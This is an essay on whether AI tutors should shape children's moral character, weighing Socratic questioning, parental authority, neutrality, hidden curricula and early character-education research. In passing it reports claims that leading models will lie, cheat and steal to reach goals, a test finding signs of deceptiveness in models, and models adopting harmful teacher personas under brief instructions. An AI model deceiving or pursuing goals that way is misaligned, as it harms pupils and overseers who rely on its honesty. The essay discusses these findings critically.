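The middle position works only if questioning a pupil is different from steering her, and a critic can fairly doubt that it is. Lara and Deckers list questions that their assistant might ask. "What makes you think that?" is open enough. But "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" is a statement phrased as a question, and "Do you know that this is not a common value?" pressures the user to conform.

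Milder questions can also carry moral views. Rossi, in *The Maieutic Machine*, wants AI to ask people whether they would reach the same conclusion if they were the person most exposed to the risks. This is a good question, but it assumes that this person's view deserves special attention. *AI Moral Enhancement* finds the same problem in the Socratic assistant's comparison with ethical theory and common sense, which presents moral content as neutral information.

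A tutor can steer learners even if every question it asks is fair. If it asks five questions of the girl who wants to hand in a chatbot's essay and none of the girl who wants to write her own, both will learn which choice needs defending.

The steering would also be hard to notice. Lara and Deckers expect reasoning with their assistant to influence people more than other people's advice does, partly because users will feel that the decision is entirely their own. That feeling would make users less likely to notice when the questions favor one side.

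Lara replies by distinguishing two versions of Socrates. One already holds a doctrine and draws the other person towards it. The other, in Plato's *Theaetetus*, compares himself to a midwife because he helps other people bring out their own ideas. Lara wants the assistant to resemble the midwife, and would let users stop at any time and ask where its information comes from. Lara also rules out a humanlike appearance and any imitation of the user's emotions, although the earlier paper with Deckers welcomed software that matched its users' personality and mood. By Lara's newer standard, the "warm, patient" manner of ChatGPT's study mode is already a risk.

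Another reply is to judge the questions by their results. *Rage against the authority machines* describes a proposal by Lara and Rodríguez-López to assess "Socratic nudges" by whether they make users argue more productively. That is a sensible test of teaching, but biased questions could pass it, because pupils might get better at arguing for the conclusion the designer prefers. A tutor would also have to question both girls about the essay.

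These measures would reduce the steering but not remove it. Still, a question leaves a pupil more room to disagree than a verdict does. She can answer "no, and here's why", and she can often check for herself whether her facts are right or her reasons contradict each other. The objection is strongest when the assistant compares her values with other people's.

A tutor that really did avoid steering would have to leave some pupils with moral views that most people reject. Lara thinks that demanding consistency, clear concepts and sound facts would rule out many widely accepted moral positions, but accepts that several incompatible ones would survive. A pupil who holds that only her own family's suffering matters might pass every check of fact and logic. The tutor could tell her that most people disagree, but could do no more. Philosophers such as Michael Hand would go further and have schools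 teach some moral standards as justified.

### Families who don't prize inquiry

Independent inquiry is itself a value, and some families reject it or rank it well below faith, obedience or loyalty. Lara concedes much of this. The assistant is meant to be neutral about what people should value but has a "strong commitment" to rational procedure, and Lara expects that only people who think an examined life is worth living will take part willingly. An adult who disagrees can ignore the software, but a child has less choice if a school has assigned it.

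A child who asked the adviser for Catholics about lying would learn how her church's teaching applies to her case. The Socratic assistant would instead ask her why she accepts the teaching. Her parents may believe that a child should first accept a faith on trust and examine it later, if at all, and they would not see this question as neutral.

Defenders can answer that schools took that side long ago. Nobody can teach science without asking for evidence, or history without comparing sources. This is a good argument for care with evidence in schoolwork, but not for questioning a child about what she learned at home.

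Siegel's more ambitious answer is that anyone who asks why we should value reasons is already asking for a reason. A parent who argues against inquiry therefore relies on it. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how early or how often a tutor should ask a child to defend her religion.

The better defence is that learning to weigh reasons serves the child's own future. A pupil with this skill can decide whether to keep or leave her parents' faith, and can question her tutor in the same way. Giving her a moral conclusion, even a correct one, doesn't equip her to do that. The argument assumes that being able to leave is good for her, which some parents deny. Defenders of the middle position would do better to drop the claim of neutrality and argue openly that inquiry is worth teaching, though they would lose some of the political appeal of seeming to avoid contested values.

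They could also have the tutor press for reasons in schoolwork, but on moral questions only when the pupil raises them. A girl writing about the Crusades would still have to say how she knows what the Crusaders wanted, but the tutor wouldn't ask whether her own religion is true unless she raised the question.

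## The case for leaving values to families, teachers and learners

On the restrained view, a tutor should teach its subject, keep the ordinary rules of conduct (such as no cheating and no insults), and otherwise leave values to people. It would tell the twelve-year-old her school's rule and give her some help with planning, but it would not argue for honesty or ask probing questions. If she asked whether the Crusaders were wicked, it would explain what they did and how people have judged them since, and suggest she ask her teacher or parents.

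### Character from people, or from no institution at all

Some supporters of restraint want more character education, provided by humans. William Bennett, a former US education secretary, and Jon Hage, the founder of a company that runs charter schools, argue for this in *AI can mimic a teacher, but it cannot shepherd a soul* (2026). They welcome software that can tutor a struggling student at midnight and spare teachers some paperwork. But they call AI "inherently amoral" and say it cannot love a student, notice when a child needs encouragement more than information, or do right when nobody is watching. They mainly fear that pupils without firm judgement of their own won't be able to tell whether an AI's answers are honest or sound.

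Part of their case is weak. They cite a report that leading models will lie, cheat and steal to reach their goals "by design", but developers have been trying to train this behaviour out of them. And even something amoral can convey a moral lesson, as a book of fables does. Their more serious claim is about what a child needs from the person teaching her.

In an opinion piece for Fox News, Christopher Mohrman, who heads the company Resilience Learning, describes parents as a child's most important moral teachers and wants schools to reinforce virtues such as hard work and honesty. The Washington Examiner's *The best defense against AI is ancient intelligence* presents a 30-lesson curriculum in which ninth-graders practise self-command and judgement. *AI in education gives us to a chance* (Hage and Pozzuoli, 2026) supports using AI in classrooms, with safeguards for privacy, teachers' authority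 and parents' rights.

Other people distrust any institution, whether company, school or government, that sets out to form children's values. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Education* objects to a federal plan to fund AI in classrooms as a "top-down imposition" on parents and states. This distrust is often selective, though a more consistent sceptic would object no matter who chose the values. In *AI can simulate a teacher, but it can’t shepherd a soul*, Ingle (2025) accuses school systems of pushing political agendas and asks whether "unelected tech companies" should decide what the next generation believes. But Ingle is president of a Christian university and wants Christian colleges to shape their students' souls.

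Schools have given parents some reason for suspicion. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* reports that 57% of American parents say nobody has asked for their views on AI tools in schools. Some parents in New York City have demanded a moratorium on classroom AI (Keierleber, *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, 2026).

Bennett and Hage can agree with a parent who distrusts all official moral teaching that AI tutors shouldn't shape values, but disagree about whether schools should. If a school hired an excellent human mentor to teach honesty, Bennett and Hage would presumably welcome it, while the parent would still object.

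### Someone who has to answer for it

One argument for restraint is that a child's character forms in relationships with people who can hold her to account and who are themselves accountable to others. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* (2025) develops the first part of this argument. Software can show pupils how to build an argument, but a teacher is also committed to arguing fairly and expects the same of them. A pupil feels respected because her teacher thinks she can meet that standard, and she minds letting the teacher down. On this account, AI has no commitments or expectations, so she can't make it proud or disappoint it, even if she deceives her teacher by handing in an essay it wrote.

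This argument goes further than the complaint that a tutor has no character to admire. A child who admires nobody in particular may still behave well because someone she likes expects it of her. The essay doesn't test how much of character develops this way. Its everyday example is the person who gives up on an online programming course. The pupils who drifted away from Khanmigo fit that pattern, though they had a simpler reason to leave, since it wouldn't give them answers.

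Someone also has to be accountable for bad advice. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, points out that parents could once switch off a television or call a teacher, but nobody can hold an algorithm to account. Parents can still complain to the company that made the algorithm or the school that bought it, however. They may also be able to read the chat, whereas a teacher's conversations in the corridor aren't recorded.

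The harder problem is working out whom to blame. Suppose a tutor persuades a boy that loyalty to his friends excuses lying for them. The company that trained the model, the one that wrote the tutoring instructions, or the school might be at fault, and each can blame the others. If a teacher had persuaded him, his parents would know whom to hold responsible.

### Whether a tutor should say "I"

Government policy now reflects the worry that children will mistake software for someone who cares about them. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) includes England's product standards for AI in schools, which have sections on emotional and social development and on manipulation. In the *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister said that AI which mimics human social cues can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children. The department's guidance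 therefore says that conversational learning tools should not call themselves "I". Under that rule, a tutor couldn't tell the girl "I can help you plan it tonight" and would have to say something like "This tool can help you plan it".

In a November podcast episode, *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, Hills and Henkel (2026) doubt that this does much good. They discuss two studies of adults. In one, people found a chatbot that said "I" no more humanlike or trustworthy than one that called itself "The system", although adding a voice made it seem more human. In the other, people who talked to a chatbot with a lively, humanlike voice fared no worse emotionally than people who used text. Participants' wellbeing depended on how heavily they used the chatbot and how they saw it.

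Young children may react differently from adults, so these studies don't refute the rule. But they suggest that a school worried about attachment should look at how long pupils spend with a tutor before looking at pronouns.

Henkel helped build Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp. The team concentrated on keeping conversations to maths and passing any worrying message to an adult. This approach, already used in working software, is close to the restrained position and doesn't depend on what the tutor calls itself.

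Two days before the episode came out, the British minister Paul Waugh took a much harder line. Answering a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots", he said that schools should not use them at all, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with having standards for conversational tools in schools, unless Waugh meant only general chatbots.

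### The child's open future

In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. It consists of what he called "rights-in-trust", which a child is too young to exercise but other people can violate in advance. They include the rights adults have to choose their own religion, work and friends. As a comparison, Feinberg noted that cutting off the legs of a two-month-old who can't yet walk would violate the baby's future right to walk down the pavement. By this reasoning, a tutor that settled a child's deepest convictions before she could judge them would be making a choice that belongs to the adult she will become.

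Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), argues that Feinberg's reasoning fails. Even if nobody may choose a woman's religion for her at thirty, it doesn't follow that nobody may choose it for her at five, because respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides now, and a five-year-old isn't autonomous yet. The comparison with cutting off a baby's legs is also misleading, because that injures the baby today and destroys her capacity to walk, rather than just closing off one place she might have walked to.

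Millum also asks how much the right is meant to protect. If it covers every option that an adult might choose, parents could hardly raise a child, since each hour of violin practice is an hour not spent on football. If it covers only the child's capacity to make choices, few people would dispute it, though it wouldn't settle any arguments about upbringing. A right to a reasonable range of skills and options is more plausible, but Feinberg's argument doesn't show which ones belong in the range, so people have to decide that on other grounds. In a later article, *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that the child's interests and other, less controversial rights can support whatever is sound in claims about an open future.

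The idea still has some force against a tutor, but how much depends on the value. A girl who has learned to be honest has lost few options worth having. If her tutor suggests every evening that success means a well-paid job, however, or that doubting one's country is disloyal, she may never seriously consider becoming a nun or a dissident, even though nobody has forbidden it. The objection is much stronger against contested ideals than against the widely shared virtues that most defenders of character teaching have in mind.

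Parents who want to keep moral teaching at home can't comfortably rely on Feinberg, because a child's right to an open future limits parents too. Feinberg discusses *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) describes the case as showing what happens to a 15-year-old who is denied a say in her own education.

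Some of the philosophers Millum quotes think the right includes a duty to develop a child's capacity for critical reflection, so it doesn't require a tutor to stay silent, either. That sounds more like an argument for teaching good thinking.

### Millions of pupils, one tutor

A child taught by people has a dozen or more teachers, who disagree about many things. John Stuart Mill feared that state schooling would make people alike, and a single AI model that teaches millions might do this more thoroughly than any education ministry.

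The best recent evidence comes from adults writing essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to answer the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. Of the people given the chatbot, 28 used it lightly, for instance to look things up, and the rest had it generate much of the text. The heavy users' essays were neutral 68.9% more often than those of people who wrote alone. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them. Light users' essays resembled those of people who wrote alone.

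The comparison between heavy and light users is weaker than it looks, because people chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone with no strong view about money may be more likely both to let the chatbot write the essay and to take a neutral position. The groups were also small, and another language model classified the essays as neutral or not.

A second experiment in the paper avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, and had models from three companies revise them using an expert's comments. The models' revisions were larger than the students' own and mostly went in the same direction, while the students' had varied. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to correct only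 the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason but left the conclusion unchanged. These were small, cheap models, and stronger ones may follow such instructions better.

Other research is less clear about whether AI changes the content of writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises a study of 880,000 texts in which language models made the writing more alike while the core content stayed the same. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most earlier studies compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, which reveals little about a pupil who writes with some help from AI.

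These findings concern only what people wrote. A man whose chatbot wrote a neutral essay may still be convinced that money buys happiness. No one set out to make these writers neutral, and a tutor that never mentioned character could have the same effect if it wrote pupils' essays for them. The study is therefore a better argument for making pupils do their own writing, which every side in this debate favours, than for keeping tutors quiet about values.

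If a popular tutor deliberately taught character, one company's view of how to weigh honesty against loyalty could reach every pupil who used it. It would be fine for millions of children to become more honest, but a loss if they all came to rank honesty and loyalty the same way, because thoughtful people disagree about which matters more.

Competition between companies might not restore the variety. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work showing that models from different developers give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Schools could instead give pupils several assistants with different roles. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that this may expose writers to a wider range of ideas, though it could also distract them.

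### What the seller wants

Companies that sell AI tutors have their own interests. *Teaching to the Tech*, from the conservative US think tank American Compass, argues that the technology industry could build good tools for children but will have little reason to if it can earn more from products that maximise engagement but hinder learning.

Teaching character would give such a company more room to serve its own interests, because the names of virtues are vague. The company could end up teaching that perseverance means opening the app every day and that curiosity means asking the tutor one more question. It might also neglect virtues that cost it money, such as contentment with what one already has. No exam would show that a tutor was teaching a self-serving version of perseverance, the way an exam would soon show that it was teaching bad algebra.

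This suspicion is reasonable but unproven. It applies less to a nonprofit such as Khan Academy. It also applies to tutors that avoid teaching values, since a maths app can use praise and streaks to keep children on the screen. England's standards address that problem more directly by restricting persuasive or exploitative design, whatever the product teaches.

### Children with nobody to ask

Leaving values to people works badly for a child who has no good teacher of character. Her parents may be absent or dishonest, and her school may have lost half its staff. Many young people already turn to chatbots for mental health guidance. The Washington Stand cites a RAND survey from late 2025 in which about one in eight American adolescents and young adults did so, mostly without telling anyone, and a later study that put the share at nearly one in five. The site treats these figures as a warning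 about AI. They also mean that students may bring personal problems to an AI tutor as well as schoolwork.

Western University's essay concedes that a student who is embarrassed to raise a taboo idea with a judgemental teacher may be better off asking an AI tutor than an online forum. It argues that such students need better access to teachers, not just to technology. That is surely right, but finding those teachers takes years, and students need help in the meantime.

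The restrained side can also say that a tutor should refer a lonely child to someone, as Rori does with worrying messages, or ask whether there is an aunt or a coach she trusts. This is a good answer when a child is in danger, but less good for everyday moral growth, because no adult wants an alert each time a pupil feels tempted to copy. The restrained side can add that lonely children are the most likely to mistake a tutor for a friend, so the pupils with most to gain from its moral guidance may also run the greatest risk.

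### What a refusal teaches

A tutor that says nothing about cheating can still affect how a student sees it. If it writes her essay without comment, she may conclude that everyone thinks this is fine. If it replies only that the feature is unavailable, she may see the rule against cheating as a technical restriction, like a blocked website.

Supporters of restraint reply that this is why they keep the ordinary rules of conduct. A tutor that says "Your school asks for essays in your own words" tells the student that copying isn't allowed and that the school made the rule. If the student asks why, the tutor can give the school's reason and suggest discussing it with a teacher. Exam invigilators enforce the same kind of rule without a talk on integrity, and nobody thinks they approve of cheating. Supporters don't have to claim that enforcing the rule has no effect on the student's values, only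 that nobody designed the tutor to change them. Bennett and Hage themselves say that new tools are "never neutral".

The reply that a chatbot's maker is only following the school's decision works best when the school has a clear rule. Many teenagers are unsure of their school's rules on AI, and some schools may not have written any. A general chatbot usually has no information about what a particular teacher allows. Its maker then has to decide what counts as cheating and can no longer give that reply.

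## Whether a tutor can avoid shaping values

If a pupil asks a chatbot to write her essay and it has no school rule to cite, it must still either write the essay or decline, and she may learn something about honesty either way. Some defenders of character teaching generalise from such cases, arguing that every tutor affects its pupils' values. They conclude that nobody can build a neutral tutor and that designers can choose only whether to shape values openly or out of sight. Critics of schools made a similar point about classrooms half a century ago.

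### The hidden curriculum

The American educationist Philip Jackson coined the phrase "hidden curriculum" in 1968 for what schools teach through their routines rather than their lessons. Jackson's *The Daily Grind* (1974) describes how American children have to get used to crowds, praise and power during the roughly 7,000 hours they spend in classrooms by the age of twelve. A child queues for the pencil sharpener, raises her hand and often isn't called on, and puts her arithmetic away when the timetable requires it. To cope, she learns to be patient or to stop wanting things.

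A teacher who praises a right answer also rewards the pupil for getting it in an approved way, since the teacher would punish the same answer if the pupil had copied it from a neighbour. Teachers lose their temper over lateness and giggling, but rarely over mistakes in long division. Jackson adds that pupils learn to pretend, for instance by feigning interest or falsely claiming to have finished their homework.

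Jackson worked from observation and did not measure what the children came to value. He also thought nobody could predict how a particular child would react. His essay is therefore better evidence of what schools reward than of the traits pupils keep.

An AI tutor would teach different hidden lessons from those of a classroom. Jackson notes that a teacher with one pupil at a time could skip most of the crowd control. A child with an AI tutor never queues for help, so she doesn't practise waiting and may come to expect help at once. No classmates see her mistakes, and she can leave a session more easily than she could leave school. But the tutor still praises her, perhaps more often than a teacher with thirty pupils could.

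In *What Should We Do with a Hidden Curriculum When We Find One?*, the philosopher Jane Martin (1976) gave a more exact definition: a hidden curriculum is what people learn in a setting without knowing it, either because nobody intended the lesson or because somebody intended it and didn't tell them. Suppose a teacher hangs Picasso prints to brighten a classroom, and one boy comes to appreciate good art. That lesson is part of the hidden curriculum for him, even if none of his classmates notice the prints.

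Martin points out that a lesson can be hidden because nobody has found it or because somebody has concealed it. These two cases correspond to incidental and concealed shaping. Martin also considers a lesson hidden until the learners themselves can readily find out about it, even if sociologists, officials and teachers already know. By that standard, an AI tutor still has a hidden curriculum if the company explains the tutor's aims only to the schools that buy it.

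Martin argues that some hidden curriculum is inevitable because any feature of a setting can teach something unintended, each learner may take away something different, and settings and learners keep changing. Reformers can remove a particular hidden lesson, but they can't remove all of them without abolishing the setting.

This seems right, and it applies to tutors as much as to schools. But it doesn't show that a tutor has a large influence on values. Martin expected even pocket calculators to have a hidden curriculum, and what pupils learn from such a curriculum may be trivial or unrelated to values. Researchers have to test the models to find out which values a tutor favors, and how strongly.

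### What models express when they play teacher

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. A panel of experts in education and related fields drew up 48 principles for AI in teaching, such as tolerating errors and attending to pupils' emotional well-being. A panel of 23 then rated them and reached consensus on 29. Autenrieth turned each of the 48 principles into three short scenarios, one that followed it, one neutral and one that went against it. This gave 144 scenarios and 10,296 possible pairs. Autenrieth asked GPT-5.1 ten times which scenario in each pair it preferred, reversing the order in half the trials.

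The choices were very consistent. Among 10,000 sampled sets of three scenarios, only 22 produced a circle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a circle about a quarter of the time.

Autenrieth then used a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each scenario a utility, a number for how strongly the AI favours it. This number varies somewhat between trials. If scenarios x and y have average utilities μx and μy, with standard deviations σx and σy, the probability of choosing x is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when the average utilities are equal and approaches 100% as μx rises further above μy. The fitted utilities predicted the AI's choice in 93% of the pairs.

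Adapting material for visually impaired pupils had the highest utility, at 6.62, and portraying Western culture as superior had the lowest, at −9.65. GPT-5.1 also favoured a tutor that shows examples and asks "What do you notice?" These choices fit principles the experts agreed on.

Autenrieth's main claim is that GPT-5.1 also takes sides where experts disagree. Of the 17 experts who answered the last round, only one wanted AI to give emotional support itself. Eight wanted it to notice stress and refer the pupil to a person, and the other eight thought both approaches mattered, depending on context. Yet scenarios on emotional topics won 60% of their comparisons, a higher share than in any other area.

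This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The experts could answer "both", but GPT-5.1 had to choose A or B, so it could show indifference only by splitting its answers over ten trials, as it did for about a tenth of the pairs. The 60% is also an average over good, neutral and bad scenarios, and emotional topics may have scored well partly because their bad scenarios were milder than, for example, sorting pupils by cultural background. The study tested only one model, in German, and Autenrieth acknowledges that it doesn't show how the model would behave in a real lesson.

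Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, told 14 models to play a teacher and rate how well the statements in two personality questionnaires, one general and one for teachers, described them. Jiang and colleagues then compared the scores with the averages of 100 working teachers. The models' profiles were more idealised than the teachers', with higher scores for honesty and humility and lower ones for emotionality. Teachers did better on some items about empathy and resilience.

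The models' profiles were also more polarised, with higher peaks and lower troughs. This may be partly because averaging a hundred people smooths out the extremes that any one teacher would show. Asking a model to rate its own honesty raises a more basic problem. As Jiang and colleagues note, such questionnaires may draw out socially desirable answers, and a model can easily produce the answer that a good teacher would give.

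*EMNLP* also includes tests closer to conduct, in which the models responded to 88 dilemmas, such as conflicts between a pupil's confidence and a school rule. Nine experts sorted the answers into three levels of moral reasoning, from self-interest (1) to universal principles (3). DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.00 in English and 2.93 in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower in Chinese than in English. Children who speak different languages might therefore hear different kinds of moral reasons from the same tutor.

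In a further test, the instructions described a bad teacher, such as a lazy or offensive one, and the model then replied to a pupil. The experts judged 13% of replies from the most resistant model harmful, and 92% from the least resistant. These are older models, and newer ones may be more resistant. But a few lines of instructions were enough to override the idealised teacher character seen in the questionnaires, so testing a model's default character is not enough to predict how a product built on it will behave.

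Other questionnaires have produced much less flattering results. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes a test by Gong of six OpenAI models on 14 psychological and educational scales. Gong found heightened signs of deceptiveness, narcissism and psychopathy. The two studies used different models and scales, but models playing teachers are unlikely to be both unusually honest and unusually deceptive, so the results probably depend heavily on which questions researchers ask.

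Watching models do a task avoids some of these problems. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam and Celik (2025) looked for values such as environmentalism, charity and diversity in how models handled ordinary requests that required some judgement. The models often differed from people and from one another. This is better evidence that a model's values affect its work, though the tasks didn't involve teaching.

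Together, these studies make it likely that an AI tutor has leanings from the start. They don't show how much those leanings come through in a lesson about fractions. They also don't show whether pupils adopt them, which researchers can find out only by studying the pupils.

### Three senses of neutrality

Whether a neutral tutor is possible also depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have debated this for decades with regard to the state, which many liberals think should not take sides between "conceptions of the good", or ideas of how to live well. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to AI developers. The definitions in Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* need little change to apply to tutors.

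A tutor is neutral in aim if its designers did not set out to make any way of life, or any value, more or less successful among pupils. It is neutral in justification if the designers' basic reasons for it don't depend on judging one way of life better than another. It is neutral in effect if it leaves every way of life about as successful as it would otherwise have been, or makes up for any difference.

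A tutor cannot be neutral in its effects on values. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls gave up on this kind of neutrality even for the state, because institutions inevitably push a society towards some ways of life. Patten observes that boring and unpopular ways of life are less likely to survive when people have basic liberties than when they have no choice. A good science tutor will make a career in medicine easier to imagine and some religious beliefs harder to hold. It is also unclear what to compare the tutor with. A tutor that declines to write essays looks like a strong moral influence compared with a chatbot that writes them on request, but lenient compared with a strict teacher.

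Neutrality of aim is possible, at least for contested values. A company can refrain from trying to make pupils more patriotic or more ambitious. It may still train its model to be polite, since it can want polite software without aiming to make pupils polite. But outsiders can't easily check what a company's aims are. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions, and a company's published principles include only the aims it chooses to state.

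Lowry (2011) says in *Perfectionism for Neutralists* that most defenders of neutrality prefer neutrality of justification. Lowry counts a policy as neutral in this sense if the reasons for it would still be good enough without any support from controversial claims about what gives life meaning. A tutor's refusal to write a pupil's essays passes this test easily, because a teacher can't help a pupil whose work she has never seen, whatever anyone believes about the good life.

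But this kind of neutrality permits too much. In Patten's example, legislators establish the majority's church only because they expect this to make the state look more legitimate. They make no judgement about whether the religion is true, yet most people would call the policy biased. Similarly, a company might fill its tutor's examples with one religion's saints because most of its customers belong to that religion and familiar names hold their attention. A child from another faith would have good reason to object.

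Patten therefore proposes "neutrality of treatment", which requires the state to accommodate different ways of life equally, whatever the results. A council that opens a field to all team sports treats cricketers and softball players alike, even if there are too few cricketers to make up a game. For a tutor, this would mean giving equally good help to a student whose essay praises convent life and one whose essay praises getting rich. Outsiders can test whether the help is equally good, whereas they can't test an intention.

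Critics sometimes object that neutrality is itself a value, and Patten accepts this. He argues that the state should be neutral because people deserve a fair opportunity to live by their own ideas of the good, and that this reason is strong but can be outweighed by others. A tutor can likewise be more or less neutral. Fisher and colleagues describe several ways for a model to get closer to neutrality, each with a drawback. Asked whether the Crusaders were wicked, a tutor could refuse to answer, which is even-handed but unhelpful. It could give only a related fact, such as the date of the First Crusade, but this may confuse the pupil. It could set out every reasonable view, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and a twelve-year-old may struggle to follow them all. Or it could give a view and make clear that it is one.

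### Withholding a solution

Suppose a boy is stuck on the equation 3x + 5 = 20. His tutor gives him a hint and shows the full solution only after he has made an attempt. England's standards for AI in schools include a similar rule, and GPT-5.1's frequent use of "What do you notice?" suggests that some models tend towards this approach without being instructed to use it.

The rule's aim depends on the designer. One designer may only want the boy to learn algebra. Another may want him to become persistent, or to prefer working things out for himself, and that is deliberate shaping. The boy would see the same hint in both cases.

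An aim that isn't neutral can still have a neutral justification. A tutor's designer may want pupils to be persistent only because persistent pupils learn more mathematics, a reason that parents with very different ideals can accept. If she wants this because she believes self-reliance is part of a good life, her justification isn't neutral either.

Evidence could help separate these reasons. If careful trials showed that pupils learned just as much when they saw the solution at once, a designer who cared only about algebra would have no reason to keep the rule. A designer who kept it anyway would presumably have another reason. The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo doesn't settle the question because it tested a whole tutor, not this rule alone.

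The effects are very unlikely to be neutral. The boy may come to think that asking for help is second best, which would conflict with the values of a family that sees learning from an elder's example as a form of respect. He may also learn to fake effort, much like the pupils Jackson watched. Nobody wanted to teach him that, but if any attempt unlocks the solution, he can type "7" without thinking. Showing the solution at once has effects too, since it may suggest that the answer matters more than understanding it.

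Wide agreement among educators doesn't make the rule neutral. Autenrieth's experts reached consensus on all seven principles about how pupils learn, including support for discovery. None of them ranked an achievement-oriented AI first among four types, and about four-fifths ranked it last. But a parent whose daughter needs a high mark to get into university might rank it first. Autenrieth also suspects that open-ended questioning better suits pupils from well-resourced schools, who are used to it.

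### From unavoidable to permissible

Every tutor influences its pupils in some way. The argument from inevitability concludes from this that designers may influence them on purpose, but that doesn't follow. A doctor can't help affecting her patients through her tone of voice, yet this gives her no right to steer their votes. Similarly, the fact that driving always puts others at some risk doesn't permit drivers to take whatever risks they like.

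Deliberate influence can also be worse than accidental influence. A designer who wants pupils to hold a value can keep adjusting the tutor until they do, whereas accidental influences may be weak or conflict with each other. She also claims a right to decide what other people's children should care about, while a designer who merely failed to foresee an effect claims no such right.

Designers have options besides open and hidden shaping. Martin lists several things educators can do once they find a hidden curriculum. They can leave a harmless one alone, change the practices that cause it, abolish the setting, or adopt the lesson as their own, openly or in secret. They can also show it to the learners, who are then better able to resist it. If a company finds that its tutor makes pupils crave praise, it can make the tutor praise them less rather than declare the craving an educational goal.

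The argument has some force where a choice is unavoidable. A tutor must either show the boy the solution or hold it back. If both options affect his values, and both teach algebra equally well, picking the one with the better effect seems no worse than choosing at random. But most character teaching is optional. A mathematics tutor never has to bring up gratitude, so a designer who adds it can't say she had no alternative.

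Defenders of a tutor that argues for honesty need premises beyond the inevitability argument. They have to show that honesty is worth teaching even to children whose families rank other things above it, and that whoever chose it had the authority to do so. The pupil must be able to examine the tutor's reasons and reject them. The teaching also has to work, and to do more good than reducing the tutor's influence would. Defenders may well be able to establish all of this for honesty, but it would be much harder for ambition or patriotism, to which the inevitability argument applies just as well.

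A restrained tutor can still be neutral in aim and justification, though not in effect. Martin thought it unrealistic to expect schools to stop forming attitudes altogether, and wanted teachers to tell pupils what a setting was teaching them. A restrained tutor could do some of this by explaining that it gives hints first because its designers think pupils learn more that way, and that a teacher can change this. Its designers would also have to look for effects they hadn't planned. Once they knew that the tutor was teaching pupils to fake an attempt, they could no longer excuse it as unintended.

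## Whether character education works in schools

An AI tutor that argues for honesty is hard to defend if its pupils don't become more honest. Hardly anyone has tested whether AI tutors have this effect. But researchers have studied character programmes in schools for about a century, and human teachers' results are the best available guide to what AI tutors might achieve.

### Giving children a chance to cheat

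By the end of the 1920s, most American school systems required pupils to take part in a character programme. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and the psychologist Mark May wanted to know how children behaved when they thought they could cheat without being caught. They published their results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930, and Fairchild (2006) describes their methods in detail. The study of deceit alone covered 10,865 pupils, who spent an average of four hours each on the tests.

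In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions. The researchers copied every paper, then returned the originals with an answer key and asked the pupils to mark their own work. They later compared the papers with the copies to see who had changed an answer. In another test, each child received a box of puzzles that also held a dime. Nobody mentioned the coin, but the researchers had numbered the boxes and could tell who kept it. A third test asked children to do a puzzle with their eyes shut, and the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeking was 1 in 4,096. Other tests used athletic contests, party games and work that pupils had to do at home without help.

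Children who cheated in one situation were often honest in another. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter on the psychology of moral traits, puts the correlation between a child's honesty in any two situations at only about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty isn't a single trait. According to their "doctrine of specificity", whether a child cheats depends on the situation, what she has learned in similar situations, and whether she sees what her behaviour implies.

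This was bad news for character education. If Hartshorne and May were right, a pupil who has learned not to copy essays must be taught separately not to cheat at party games. Children who belonged to organisations that claimed to teach honesty cheated about as much as other children. An individual child's knowledge of right and wrong did not predict her behaviour. Hartshorne and May thought that the usual ways of teaching ideals "probably do little good and may do some harm".

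Hartshorne and May rightly called these lessons for teachers tentative, because they hadn't run a conclusive experiment on teaching. The children who joined clubs, for example, may already have differed from the rest. Some results were more hopeful. Pupils in the progressive schools they tested cheated less than pupils in most of the conventional ones, and moral knowledge did go with conduct when they compared whole groups instead of individuals. They advised schools to worry less about devices for teaching honesty and to give pupils regular occasions to practise it. An Aristotelian would agree but, unlike Hartshorne and May, would expect the practice to spread to other parts of a child's life.

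### What a correlation of 0.20 allows

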